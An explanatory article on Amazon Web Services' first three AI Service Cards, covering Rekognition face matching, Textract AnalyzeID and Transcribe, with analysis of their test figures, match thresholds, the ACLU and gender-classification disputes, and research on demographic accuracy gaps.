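# AWS AI Service Cards: the 2022 launch and the first three cards

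## What AWS launched in November 2022, and what the three cards share

AI Service Cards are public documents in which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains what its AI services are for, where they stop working well, how it built and tested them, and how customers should deploy them. AWS published the first three on 30 November 2022, during re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas. They covered face matching in Amazon Rekognition; the AnalyzeID feature of Amazon Textract, which reads US identity documents; and transcription of recorded US English in Amazon Transcribe (AWS, 2022).

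### Services, models and the people who use them

A cloud AI service is a ready-made function that a business calls over the internet and builds into its own software. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how a call works. The customer's program sends a request that names the function it wants, such as detecting faces, and includes an input, such as a photograph. The provider checks the customer's credentials and budget, runs the input through models it has already trained, returns the result and charges for the use. The customer needs programmers but no machine-learning specialists. However, it has little or no control over the models or their training data.

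A model is a single trained component, and a service may contain several. AnalyzeID has two, according to AWS's card for the feature, *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*. One model finds the text in a photograph of a driving licence. The other takes the whole image plus that text and returns labelled fields, such as a first name or a document number. The customer receives their joint output. Early coverage blurred the distinction between models and services. SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces AI Service Cards to improve responsible use of AI* (2022) and *Transparency for AI as a Service*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, both described the cards as documents about models.

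A business customer stands between AWS and the person who uses the technology. In Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns, University of Pennsylvania computer scientists who also work with AWS as Amazon Scholars, give the example of a health care system that buys speech transcription from AWS and offers it to its doctors, who dictate notes on their rounds. The doctors are the end users, and the health system is the customer. The customer workflow is everything the health system sets up around the service, including the microphones, the rules for checking a transcript, and the people who do the checking. AWS controls none of that workflow, which explains much of what it put in the cards.

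### The launch and its timing

Vasi Philomin, a vice president in AWS's AI division, and Peter Hallinan, who leads its responsible AI work, announced the cards on the company's machine-learning blog. They gave the audience as customers, technologists, researchers and "other stakeholders". In the same post AWS named six dimensions of responsible AI:

- Fairness and bias: how a system affects different groups of users, for example by gender or ethnicity.
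- Explainability: mechanisms for understanding and evaluating a system's outputs.
- Privacy and security: the protection of data from theft and exposure.
- Robustness: mechanisms that keep a system operating reliably.
- Governance: processes within an organisation that define, implement and enforce responsible practice.
- Transparency: communicating information about a system so that stakeholders can make informed choices about using it.

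The cards were AWS's instrument for the last of these. (On the same day AWS released SageMaker Model Cards, a separate tool with which customers document models they have built themselves.)

*Amazon to warn customers on limitations of its AI*, a Reuters report by Dastin and Dave (2022), gives Amazon's explanation for the November 2022 launch. Kearns said the decision followed privacy and fairness audits of the company's software, and that the cards would address ethical concerns publicly at a time when regulation was approaching. In the reporters' own interpretation, Amazon was trying to change its image, because a public dispute with civil liberties critics some years earlier had left the impression that it cared less about AI ethics than its peers did. Rekognition had drawn much of the criticism, and Amazon had suspended police use of its face recognition in 2020. The choice of services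 fits this interpretation, since Dastin and Dave report that Amazon deliberately began with software that touches on sensitive demographic matters.

The regulation Kearns had in mind was still in draft. Lewicki and colleagues describe the two main proposals of the period. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required impact assessments for certain automated decision systems, and the European Union's AI Act would require those responsible for high-risk systems to manage risks and be transparent. AWS connected the cards to this debate in the week of the launch, when Foster, its director of AI public policy, presented them in *Protecting Consumers and Promoting Innovation* as part of an argument about how lawmakers should proceed. She wanted any regulation to separate high-risk applications from those that pose little or no risk, which she called the great majority, and she described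 responsible AI as a duty shared by developers and deployers.

Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told VentureBeat that the cards were a sign of Amazon catching up with Microsoft and Google, after it had "denied responsible AI" in the past and fallen behind. She said Amazon has a good record of catching up once it commits effort and money, and pointed to its hiring of Kearns and Roth in 2020 as an earlier step. IBM and Google had both published comparable disclosures before Amazon did.

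These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for some is stronger than for others. Kearns was speaking for his employer, and the Reuters report contains no findings from the audits he mentioned. Journalists inferred that Amazon wanted to repair its image, and an analyst inferred that it was racing Microsoft and Google. The link to regulation has the strongest support, since both Kearns and AWS's policy director made it. Kearns thought the most important thing about the launch was the commitment to continue and expand the series. AWS kept that commitment, announcing further cards in December 2024 for generative models, including its Nova family (AWS, 2024).

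### The four-part template

Every card follows the same plan. It opens with basic concepts: what the customer submits, what comes back, and what counts as an error. It then describes the intended uses and limitations, so that a customer can judge whether the service suits the job. In the AWS launch post, Philomin and Hallinan give the example of a company that wants automatic transcripts of an international neuroscience conference. Transcribe comes with a general vocabulary, so the company would have to add scientific terms to get good results.

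AWS reports its test results in the third part, on design, which has nine entries. Three explain how the machine learning works, what performance to expect and how AWS tests, and the other six each cover one dimension of responsible AI. The entries differ a good deal in substance. AWS gives measured results specific to the service under fairness, but under governance it prints the same sentence in all three cards. That sentence lists internal practices such as design consultations, assessments by AWS's responsible AI specialists and reviews with customers, but includes no findings from them about face matching or transcription.

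In the last part, on deployment, AWS describes what customers can adjust, including input quality and, for faces and documents, the score above which their software accepts a result.

### What the date on a card means

Near the top of each card, AWS gives a date that identifies the service release the card covers, not when AWS last edited the text. The AnalyzeID card covers the release "current as of November 7, 2022", about three weeks before the first cards appeared. The date is 22 November 2023 for Transcribe and 30 October 2024 for Rekognition face matching.

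The AnalyzeID card is the clearest case of AWS revising parts of a card after the launch without changing its date. *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* (2025), a PDF of the card with a 2025 copyright notice, is still dated November 2022. AWS named six dimensions at the launch, but the card's glossary has eight terms. It adds safety and controllability (the steering and monitoring of a system's behaviour) and changes robustness to "veracity and robustness". AWS now uses this list across the company, including in *Responsible AI*, its general page on the subject. The card's deployment advice, a few paragraphs above the glossary, still has the original six dimensions. AWS left the date unchanged because the date refers to the software.

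The Rekognition card, by contrast, is dated almost two years later but still has the old six-term glossary, so a later date on a card doesn't guarantee newer wording.

AWS has changed the definitions in its glossary as well as the labels. In 2022 it defined privacy and security as protecting data from theft and exposure. The later definition also covers whether a company obtained and used the data appropriately. The definition of governance, which first covered practices within one organisation, now includes the whole supply chain of providers and deployers.

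The test results in the AnalyzeID card apply to the November 2022 release, although AWS may have reworded the text around them. The results in the current Transcribe and Rekognition cards apply to releases from 2023 and 2024, so they can't be used as launch figures. Some of the wording dates from the launch. Dastin and Dave saw two of the cards and quoted a limitation on blurred and obstructed faces from one and a warning about inconsistent audio inputs from the other, and both passages appear almost unchanged in the later versions. The rest of the shared wording is certain only for the later versions.

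### What AWS repeats in all three cards

The three cards share much of their text, with faces, documents or speech filled in as needed. The shared text relies on what AWS calls confounding variation, meaning differences in the input that the service should ignore. A face matcher has to tell two people apart but ignore differences between photographs of the same person, such as lighting, head angle, a hat or a sunburn. For identity documents, confounding variation includes glare on the laminate, patterned backgrounds, wear from a pocket or purse, and fingers covering the text. For speech, it includes background noise, echo and distant microphones.

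Ignoring irrelevant variation can make a service less sensitive to differences that matter. In the Rekognition card, AWS concedes that the service can't be both highly sensitive to the small differences between identical twins and highly insensitive to make-up that enhances someone's cheekbones, so no single setting suits every use.

Customers control much of the confounding variation, and AWS illustrates this in each card with two hypothetical applications, A and B, that use the same service.

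| Card and date of the release | Application A | Application B |
|---|---|---|
| Rekognition face matching, October 2024 | Unlocking a smartphone with sharp, well-lit selfies taken from the front | Opening a building's door with dimmer, blurrier pictures from a doorway camera |
| Textract AnalyzeID, November 2022 | A security agent puts visitors' driving licences through an office document scanner | A job applicant holds a licence up to a webcam during a video interview |
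| Transcribe, November 2023 | Captions for a television talk show, with several voices per channel, good microphones and hardly any background noise | Records of calls to a contact centre, with one voice per channel, speakers close to the microphone and unscripted talk |

AWS concludes each time that A and B will probably have different error rates, even if both customers deploy the service perfectly. It gives no figures for any of the pairs. For faces and documents, a reader can guess that B will do worse. For speech, it is unclear which will do worse, because the talk show has better microphones but the contact centre has the simpler task of one voice at a time.

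Differences like these can also become a fairness problem. In their Amazon Science article, Roth and Kearns imagine a hospital floor where new imaging equipment gives off noise at a frequency absent from AWS's training and test data. Transcription errors would probably rise on that floor, possibly more for some accents than for others, and AWS could not have tested for this in advance.

AWS states in every card that no single test dataset gives an absolute picture of performance, because datasets differ in the groups of people they contain, the amount of confounding variation and the quality of their labels. A service's scores therefore vary between datasets, both overall and for each group. AWS defines some groups by demographic traits, others by features such as facial hair, licence layout or type of recording equipment, and sometimes combines the two. AWS says it tests on several datasets,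 works to raise the scores of the groups for which the service did worst, improves its collection of datasets and then repeats the process.

This method is sensible, since a good average can hide poor results for a smaller group, but the cards give outsiders little to check it with. AWS doesn't state how many datasets it uses or how small a gap between groups has to be before it stops work, and in each card it illustrates the service's fairness with results from one dataset. In the AWS launch post, Philomin and Hallinan called such results "just a starting point" and urged customers to test repeatedly on their own data. AWS gives the same advice in the opening paragraph of each card.

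The rest of the shared text is advice to customers. For high-risk or sensitive applications, such as those that inform decisions about someone's rights or access to essential services, AWS advises customers to include human review "where appropriate", which leaves the judgement to the customer.

Customers should also set policies for which inputs they accept and how staff combine the service's output with their own judgement, and apply those policies consistently across demographic groups. For example, if a bank took scanned licences from customers at its city branches and webcam pictures from everyone else, rural customers would face more errors even though the service was the same. The warning about audio inputs that Reuters quoted on launch day is part of this advice, so the advice dates from the launch, at least for Transcribe.

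AWS says results can also drift, or change over time, either because the customer begins to submit different material or because AWS changes the service. It recommends periodic retesting in both cases. The second cause is more of a problem for customers because, as Lewicki and colleagues point out, a provider can change a service of this kind without its users knowing.

In all three cards, AWS promises never to share one customer's inputs and outputs with another. Customers can also opt out of having AWS train on their content, through the account-management tool AWS Organizations or any other mechanism AWS may provide. This provision is the same in *Amazon Transcribe* (2024), the card for the speech service, as in the cards for faces and documents. An opt-out implies that AWS may train on the content unless the customer objects. Only customers can opt out. For the people whose faces, licences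 and voices pass through the services, AWS suggests only that customers consider telling them about the machine learning, where appropriate, and give end users a way to send feedback.

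## The Rekognition face matching card

Amazon Rekognition analyses images and video, but its card covers only face matching, which measures how similar two faces are. The card does not cover features that recognise celebrities or estimate a person's age and gender. The launch version already included the card's two use cases, which *Transparency for AI as a Service* mentions, and its exclusion of nonhuman faces, which the trade publication Biometric Update quotes in *Amazon rolling out 'AI Service Cards' for transparency on facial recognition limitations*. No copy of the November 2022 test figures has surfaced, so the only available results are in the card for the 30 October 2024 release.

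### How Rekognition compares faces

AWS says Rekognition compares faces in four steps. It finds the face in each image, then crops out the head and turns it upright. It converts each cropped image into a face vector, a list of numbers that represents the face. Finally, it compares the two vectors and returns a similarity score from 0 (very little similarity) to 100 (very high similarity).

The conversion into vectors depends on training. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that developers usually give the model two images and adjust its internal numbers so that the score goes up if the images show the same person and down if they show different people. After enough training, the model can also compare people who weren't in its training data.

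A score of 95 doesn't mean a 95% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. However, AWS's undated Q&A, *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, describes the score as a measure of how likely the faces are to be the same person, though it adds that even 99 is no guarantee. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the confidence levels of face recognition systems may not correspond to true probabilities.

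Customers can call two functions, CompareFaces and SearchFaces. CompareFaces does one-to-one matching, such as checking a selfie against a passport photograph. If the first image contains several faces, the function compares the largest with up to 15 faces in the second, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*. SearchFaces does one-to-many matching by comparing a face with a collection and returning the matches in order of similarity. Customers must build their own collections, which store face vectors, not photographs.

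### Who decides what counts as a match

Customers, not Rekognition, decide whether two images show the same person. They can set a similarity threshold (the score above which their software treats two faces as a match), have staff look at the pictures, or do both. Rekognition doesn't provide reasons for its scores. AWS suggests that customers who doubt a score inspect the faces directly.

AWS sorts applications into two use cases. One is identity verification, in which a business such as a bank checks a new or returning user. The photographs come from official documents and posed selfies and are usually good, so the business needs only a few images per person and can build a collection of millions of people. Because some users will try to cheat, AWS suggests checking the images by hand or requiring a high score, such as 95.

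In the media use case, an application looks for known people in photographs and videos, such as relatives in holiday films. AWS suggests that a lower score, such as 80, may be enough here, because one person can look very different from picture to picture and few people have a reason to cheat. When images vary this much, it advises customers to store several pictures of each person in different poses and lighting and at different ages.

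Both numbers are only examples. AWS tells customers to collect typical pairs of images, label each pair as the same person or not, and try different thresholds until the results satisfy them. The right setting depends on which error would do more harm. A false match, in which the software treats two people as the same person, could let a stranger into a bank account, while a false non-match locks out the account's owner.

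### The limits and the police moratorium

AWS intends face matching for human faces only, not for cartoons or other nonhuman figures. It also rules out images too blurred or grainy for a person to recognise the face, and faces that hair, hands or objects largely cover. The Federation of American Scientists describes how US police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he hadn't committed after face recognition software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly covered face. He spent 17 months in jail. The Federation presents this as a failure of face recognition in general, not of Rekognition, but AWS's limits would exclude such a picture.

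In 2021 Amazon indefinitely extended its moratorium on police use of Rekognition, Biometric Update reports, and the moratorium was still in force in AWS's service terms of 11 May 2026. It covers only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. AWS doesn't mention the exemption in the card, although it lists identifying missing children among the service's uses.

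The same terms contain rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. Regulating a use that is under a moratorium is odd, and the terms don't make the reason clear. Perhaps AWS doesn't count every law enforcement agency as a police department, or wants the rules in place in case it lifts the moratorium.

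Two disputes have concerned Amazon's compliance with the moratorium. After the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the service has many features unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach. In Britain, a litigant named Forrest alleged that police had run Rekognition against millions of mugshots. AWS denied any breach, and Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* notes that nobody had yet verified his documents.

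### What the iBeta figures mean

As evidence of fairness, AWS reports an evaluation by iBeta, a testing laboratory with accreditation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). iBeta used well-lit photographs with no blur and nothing covering the face. The dataset had six groups, defined by skin tone and gender, and the threshold was 95. AWS gives two results:

- The true match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score above the threshold. The lowest rate in any group was 99.97185%.
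- The true non-match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score below the threshold. The lowest rate in any group was 99.99988%.

AWS doesn't name the groups, and the two figures may come from different ones.

Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the error rates. At worst, about 1 in 3,550 same-person pairs failed to match, and about 1.2 in every million different-person pairs matched falsely. These are very good results for one-to-one checks. At that false match rate, a stranger trying to pass as a randomly chosen account holder would succeed about once in 830,000 attempts.

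Searching a collection is riskier because every face in it is another chance of a false match. At the same rate, one search of a million faces would produce 1.2 false matches on average. The customer would typically get about one wrong face along with the right one if the person is in the collection, and only wrong matches if the person isn't. A business that ran 10,000 such searches a day would get about 12,000 false matches daily. Collections of this size are realistic, since AWS says that those used for identity verification can run to millions of people.

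The same software can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable, depending on what the errors are divided by. Comparitech, a consumer technology website, describes this problem in police trials of face recognition. The error rate is tiny if the denominator includes all the faces that the software correctly left unmatched. Researchers at the University of Essex instead divided the wrong matches by the reported matches and got an error rate of 81%.

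The worked example also assumes that iBeta's rate would hold outside the test, which is doubtful for poor images. Blur, shadow and odd angles hide the details that distinguish faces. AWS's card gives the example of two people who differ only in the shape of their eyes and look the same in identical sunglasses. Poor images also lower the scores of same-person pairs, so a customer may be tempted to lower the threshold, which would let through more false matches. According to the Federation of American Scientists, accuracy is much lower in uncontrolled settings such as surveillance footage, and the gaps between demographic groups seem larger there. A customer's collection may also contain twins and other relatives, who are harder to tell apart than strangers.

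The figures are also misleadingly precise. AWS doesn't state how many people or pairs iBeta tested. A single failure among about 3,550 same-person pairs would produce the true match rate that AWS reports, and one failure more or fewer would change it considerably. The true non-match rate must come from at least 800,000 pairs, but 1,300 people with one photograph each would supply that many. The results are strong evidence that Rekognition works well on good photographs across the six groups, but they can't show how the groups compare on bad ones. AWS gives no results for the media use case or for a threshold of 80.

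### The ACLU test and the 99% threshold

The threshold had been central to a public dispute four years before the first cards. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to search 25,000 arrest photographs for every member of the US Congress. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018), by ACLU attorney Jacob Snow, explains that the test used the default settings and cost $12.33. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

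Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. It said the default of 80% suited many general uses but law enforcement should use at least 99%, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon also repeated the search on a collection 30 times larger and reported no misidentifications, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018).

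Amazon was right that the threshold matters, but its own advice had been inconsistent. Route Fifty also quotes a spokesperson who recommended "at least 95% or higher" for police. According to a timeline in *About-Face*, by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Amazon and a police client had published a blog post that used a threshold of 85 in an example shortly before the ACLU's test. In early 2019, journalists reported that a police client in Oregon used no minimum. Its system displayed the five closest faces, however low their scores. An AWS manager defended this by saying that people reviewed every lead, and Amazon later returned to recommending 99.

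The ACLU's test searched 25,000 photographs for 535 members of Congress, which takes about 13.4 million comparisons. Its 28 false matches amount to a rate of roughly 2 per million, but they affected one member in 19. At the worst-group rate in the current card, 1.2 per million at a threshold of 95, the same number of comparisons would produce about 16 false matches. This isn't a forecast, because the photographs and software were different, but it shows that a threshold of 95 isn't obviously safe for searches on this scale.

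The racial disparity is harder to interpret because it rests on only 28 cases and Snow doesn't give the racial make-up of the arrest photographs. A group with more faces in a collection has more potential lookalikes there, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

In the card, AWS addresses part of this dispute by explaining the effect of the threshold, warning that larger collections carry a greater risk of lookalikes, and telling customers to take more care with them. But AWS doesn't mention a threshold of 99 there, or warn customers that 80 was the default. The card's example threshold for identity verification, 95, also contradicts AWS's advice elsewhere. In its questions and answers on facial recognition, AWS recommends 99 wherever highly accurate matches are important, and uses 99 in an example of checking an employee's face along with a badge. To choose between the two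 settings, a customer would need both match rates at each, and AWS gives them only for 95.

### The gender classification study

The second dispute concerned a different function, gender classification. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested how well commercial services identified the gender of members of parliament from photographs. As of August 2018, Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. Eticas Foundation's *Gender and racial bias across facial recognition systems* notes that the rate was zero for lighter-skinned men.

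Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main objection was that facial analysis, which assigns attributes such as gender to a single face, uses different technology and training data from face matching. He also said the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and hadn't disclosed their confidence threshold. AWS had tested gender classification on 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. It had also tested matching against a million faces and found no false matches at a threshold of 99.

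Wood was right to distinguish gender classification from face matching. Software that mislabels a woman as a man may still be able to tell her apart from other women, so an error rate for gender doesn't measure errors in matching. But the distinction is no defence of the gender classifier, which was what Raji and Buolamwini had tested. Wood also gave no error rates for gender, and no true match rate for the matching test. A high enough threshold will always eliminate false matches, but the software will then miss genuine ones. POGO reports that more than 70 AI researchers signed an open letter that accused Amazon of misrepresenting the study's technical details.

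The card fills one gap in Wood's reply, because iBeta's figures cover matching itself, include both match rates and take account of skin tone and gender. It doesn't document the gender classifier or resolve the researchers' broader concern, since the Federation of American Scientists finds that face recognition systems have consistently done worse on women than on men and worse on Black people than on white people.

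### Independent tests since 2019

Amazon's gender classification had improved by October 2019, when *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested it on pictures of 80 celebrities. It was right 99.75% of the time, with a gap of half a percentage point between the best and worst groups. The pictures were different from those in the earlier study, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Amazon's age estimates were right only 58.40% of the time, even with a margin of eight years, and were 29.10 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues, whose results don't cover face matching, suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have examined.

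NIST runs standard tests of face recognition software, but in 2019 AWS said that Rekognition couldn't take part because nobody can download it and run it elsewhere. Before AWS amended the post on 1 February 2019, Wood had written that NIST's test was for a simple model in isolation, whereas Rekognition combined several. Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing* preserves his original wording. Neither version rules out other kinds of outside testing, since the ACLU had tested the live service as an ordinary customer.

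iBeta has also tested Face Liveness, a separate Rekognition feature that checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. Borgstrom (2023), in *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter*, reports that it complied with Level 2 of the international standard for detecting such attacks and that none of the attempts to fool it succeeded. This is useful for identity verification, where a cheat might hold up someone else's photograph, but it doesn't measure whether Rekognition matches faces correctly. No independent test of its matching on blurred or badly lit photographs appears to be public.

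## The Textract AnalyzeID and Transcribe cards

AnalyzeID extracts text from photographs of identity documents, and Transcribe converts recorded speech to text. AWS tests each by comparing its output with a correct version that a person prepared or checked.

### How AnalyzeID reads a document

The first of AnalyzeID's two models performs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the printing in an image into text. For a driving licence, this produces a jumble of words and numbers, in which the second model identifies fields such as the name and street. AWS describes the result as pairs of a key, such as "Date of Issue", and a value, such as 03/18/2018.

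Some keys appear on the document beside their values, but others are only implied. For example, a licence may have "María" in the middle without a "first name" label. AWS doesn't explain how the model infers a missing key, though it presumably uses the word's position and what surrounds it.

Documents also use different labels for the same thing. A licence may have "LIC#" where a passport has "Passport No.", and AnalyzeID returns both numbers as "Document ID Number". It sorts everything into 21 standard fields, so a customer's software can treat licences and passports alike. According to AWS's *Amazon Textract announces updates to its Analyze ID API* (2022), published six days before the date on the card, the feature extracts 19 fields from licences and 10 from passports, so at least eight must be common to both. The same update added the machine-readable code on passports and gave customers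 the full OCR text along with the labelled fields. Customers can compare the two to tell whether AnalyzeID misread a name or put it in the wrong field.

AWS intends AnalyzeID for US passports and driving licences from US states. It hasn't trained the feature on documents from territories such as Puerto Rico, or on birth certificates or global entry cards. A bank using AnalyzeID would need another way to enrol a Puerto Rican customer with a valid local licence. AWS doesn't describe any check that a document is genuine, and AnalyzeID could correctly read every field on a good forgery.

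AWS suggests modest uses, such as a new bank customer scanning a licence instead of typing in the details, or a patient confirming an address when booking an appointment. In both cases, the person knows the correct details and can fix mistakes on screen, provided the software displays the extracted fields.

### What an F1 score means for one licence

AWS measures AnalyzeID with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned fields that are right) and recall (the share of the document's fields that AnalyzeID returned correctly). A licence with 20 fields shows how it works:

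| What AnalyzeID returns | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 fields right, 1 wrong | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 19 fields right, 1 left out | 100% | 95% | 97.4% |
| 17 fields right, 3 left out | 100% | 85% | 91.9% |

A wrong field lowers F1 more than a missing one because it reduces both precision and recall. AnalyzeID gives every field a confidence score, so customers can have their software discard fields below a threshold. Discarding the one wrong field raises F1 from 95% to 97.4%. If a stricter threshold also removes two correct fields, F1 drops to 91.9%, even though all the remaining fields are correct. Some customers may still prefer the stricter threshold, because a user is more likely to notice an empty box than a wrong digit in a document number.

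AWS based its published result on the front sides of driving licences from all 50 states. The lowest F1 for any state was 95%. AWS also grouped the licences by holders' age, veteran status and length of last name, and the lowest F1 for any of these groups was 99%. AWS doesn't name the weakest state or group, or give the confidence threshold or the number of licences.

On 20-field licences, an F1 of 95% corresponds to about one wrong field per licence, and 99% to about one wrong field in every five licences. If the errors fell at random, about 36% of licences from the weakest state would have no mistakes, compared with 82% at an F1 of 99%. In practice, errors probably cluster. AnalyzeID might misread the same field on every licence from a state because of an awkward design, or a few bad photographs might cause most of the mistakes. F1 doesn't show which is happening, and it counts a wrong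 date of issue as heavily as a wrong name.

### Why the weakest state scores below the weakest group

AnalyzeID did much worse on the weakest state than on the weakest demographic group, even though both results come from the same licences, because each state has its own licence designs, while people of a given age or with long surnames live in every state. Suppose AnalyzeID scores 95% in one state and 99.5% in each of the other 49. A group spread evenly across the 50 states would score about 99.4%, only 0.1 percentage points lower than it would without the weak state.

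The two figures also limit how many states could have scored poorly. If the demographic groups cover everyone in the dataset, the overall score must be about 99% or more. If each state also contributed the same number of licences, at most ten states could have scored as low as 95%.

However, averaging across states could hide a problem for a smaller group, such as people with long surnames in the weakest state. AWS gives no results for combinations of state and demographic group, or for gender or ethnicity. Gender and ethnicity matter less for reading text than for matching faces, but they may still matter because accents, hyphens and double surnames are more common in some communities than in others. The result also excludes passports, although AnalyzeID supports them.

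The attention to geography dates from the launch. *Transparency for AI as a Service* reported that AWS had chosen training data for AnalyzeID from a wide range of regions.

### How Transcribe turns sound into words

The Transcribe card dated 22 November 2023 covers transcribing recorded US English, which AWS describes in three steps. Transcribe first picks out acoustic features, the properties of the sound that help distinguish words. From these it generates several word sequences the speaker might have said. It then uses a language model, which estimates how plausible a sequence of words is, to rank the candidates, and returns the top one.

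Transcribe has to rank possible transcripts because sound alone often can't determine which words were spoken. "Ice flow" and "ice floe" sound identical, and only the context shows which is right. AWS uses this pair to explain custom language models, which customers can train to handle the language of their own field, such as climate science. Customers can also supply a custom vocabulary, which is a simpler list of individual names, brands and acronyms. They can request the lower-ranked transcripts too, which may contain the right word if the top one doesn't.

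AWS intends the feature for natural human speech and US English words. The intended use excludes synthetic speech and voices altered mechanically or digitally, such as a witness's disguised voice. Transcribe can also label who spoke when, which AWS calls diarization. The card gives a limit of 10 speakers, which AWS raised to 30 in May 2024, according to *Document history for Amazon Transcribe*.

### Counting the errors in a transcript

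To illustrate errors, AWS imagines a speaker who says "This system can really recognize speech" and a transcript that reads "This system can wreck a nice beach". The standard way to score this is to line up the two sentences so that they differ in as few places as possible:

| Spoken | This | system | can | really | recognize | speech | (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | This | system | can | wreck | a | nice | beach |
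| Result | right | right | right | substitution | substitution | substitution | insertion |

There are four errors. The speaker said six words, so the word error rate is 4/6, or 67%.

AWS's card labels "wreck" as a substitution for "recognize", "nice" as an extra word and "really" as a missing one. These labels fit the sounds better, but they lead to a different count of five errors once "a" is counted as another extra word and "beach" as a substitution for "speech". According to AWS's *Evaluating an automatic speech recognition service*, the word error rate uses the minimum number of corrections, regardless of what the software misheard, so the correct count is four.

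Three of the seven words in the transcript are right, so precision is 43%. Transcribe found three of the six spoken words, so recall is 50%. Together, these give an F1 score of 6/13, or about 46%. Better transcripts have higher F1 scores and lower word error rates. The word error rate has no upper limit because a transcript can contain any number of extra words.

Both measures depend on what counts as the same word. AWS gives the example of a transcript with "four hundred fifty dollars" where the reference has "$450", along with a few other differences in spelling and punctuation. The transcript is essentially correct but has a word error rate of 90%. AWS recommends converting both texts to one style before counting. It doesn't state in the 2023 card which conventions it applied to its own results.

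### The 2023 results for US English

In the card for the November 2023 release, AWS reports a test on natural speech from 65 demographic groups. AWS defined the groups by age, ancestry, gender and regional dialect, often in combination, as in "Female+European". For every group, F1 was at least 92% and speaker label accuracy was at least 98%.

An F1 of 92% sounds better than the equivalent word error rate, which could be anywhere from 8 errors per 100 spoken words, if all are substituted words, to about 17, if all are extra words. The rate varies because a substituted word lowers both precision and recall, while a missing word lowers only recall and an extra word only precision. AWS lists word error rate among its measures in the card but doesn't publish the figure. This makes Transcribe harder to compare with its rivals because, as AWS notes, word error rate is the most common measure of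 accuracy in speech recognition.

The 92% probably describes a newer system than the one AWS documented at the launch. In November 2023, AWS moved transcription of recorded audio to a much larger model, trained on millions of hours of audio in more than 100 languages. AWS's *Amazon Transcribe announces a new speech foundation model-powered ASR system* reports accuracy gains of 20% to 50% for most languages, and 30% to 70% for telephone speech. Customers got the new model without changing their software. The launch card's test results have not been found. In the AWS launch post, Philomin and Hallinan describe the card's scope but give no figures, so readers can't compare the two versions of the card to measure how much Transcribe improved.

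A single minimum for 65 groups also hides any differences between dialects. AWS gave more detail for British English in a card dated 18 December 2023, testing 58 groups and reporting a minimum F1 of 93% for British English, 93% for Welsh English and 89% for Scottish English. Transcribe had to identify the variety of English during this test, so some of the Scottish errors may come from misidentifying it. Scottish customers still get a specific figure, but customers in New York or Alabama can't learn from the US card how well Transcribe handles local speech.

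Outside researchers have found large accuracy gaps between speakers of American English. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on bias in speech recognition, summarises work by Koenecke and colleagues, who tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. All five made more errors for African American speakers than for white speakers, with word error rates averaging 35% and 19% across the systems. The paper also describes a study by Harris and colleagues in which speech recognition did worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

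Koenecke and colleagues published their results in 2020, before AWS changed the model, so those results don't contradict the card. Even the worst reading of AWS's result, a word error rate of 17%, is about half the rate they found for Black speakers. But the two tests used different recordings, and AWS gives no separate figure for African American speakers that would show whether the gap has closed.

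On its blog, AWS recommends that customers testing Transcribe on their own recordings use at least 800 short stretches of speech, ideally each from a different person. Someone must transcribe these by hand. That is feasible for an overall score, but a customer who wanted a sample of this size for each of 65 groups would need up to 52,000 stretches, depending on how much the groups overlapped.

### The May 2026 rewrite

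AWS replaced this card with a much longer one, dated 26 May 2026. The new card covers live as well as recorded speech, and more than 100 languages. AWS keeps the exclusions for synthetic and altered voices and adds exclusions for music and other non-speech sounds, for identifying people by their voices, and for covert surveillance. The new card recommends custom vocabularies for specialised terms and no longer mentions custom language models.

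The Transcribe card also describes its technology more exactly. A neural network estimates the probability of various pieces of text at each moment of the recording. A language model scores the possible transcripts, and a search procedure picks the best. If the customer has supplied a custom vocabulary, Transcribe raises the probability of its terms during the search.

AWS now works through one use in detail, the analysis of calls to a contact centre, and lists six types of error "ranked in order of estimated negative impact":

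| Position | Type of error | AWS's estimate of its impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong word for a critical term, such as a product name or account number | Medium-high |
| 2 | Important words missing | Medium |
| 3 | Words added that nobody spoke | Low-medium |
| 4 | Speech attributed to the wrong person | Medium |
| 5 | Personal information left in the transcript | Medium-high |
| 6 | Other content removed as if it were personal information | Low-medium |

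The estimates don't match the ranking. Personal information left in a transcript is fifth, but AWS rates it as highly as the error ranked first. The list is still more useful than a single accuracy score because it shows why two transcripts with the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm.

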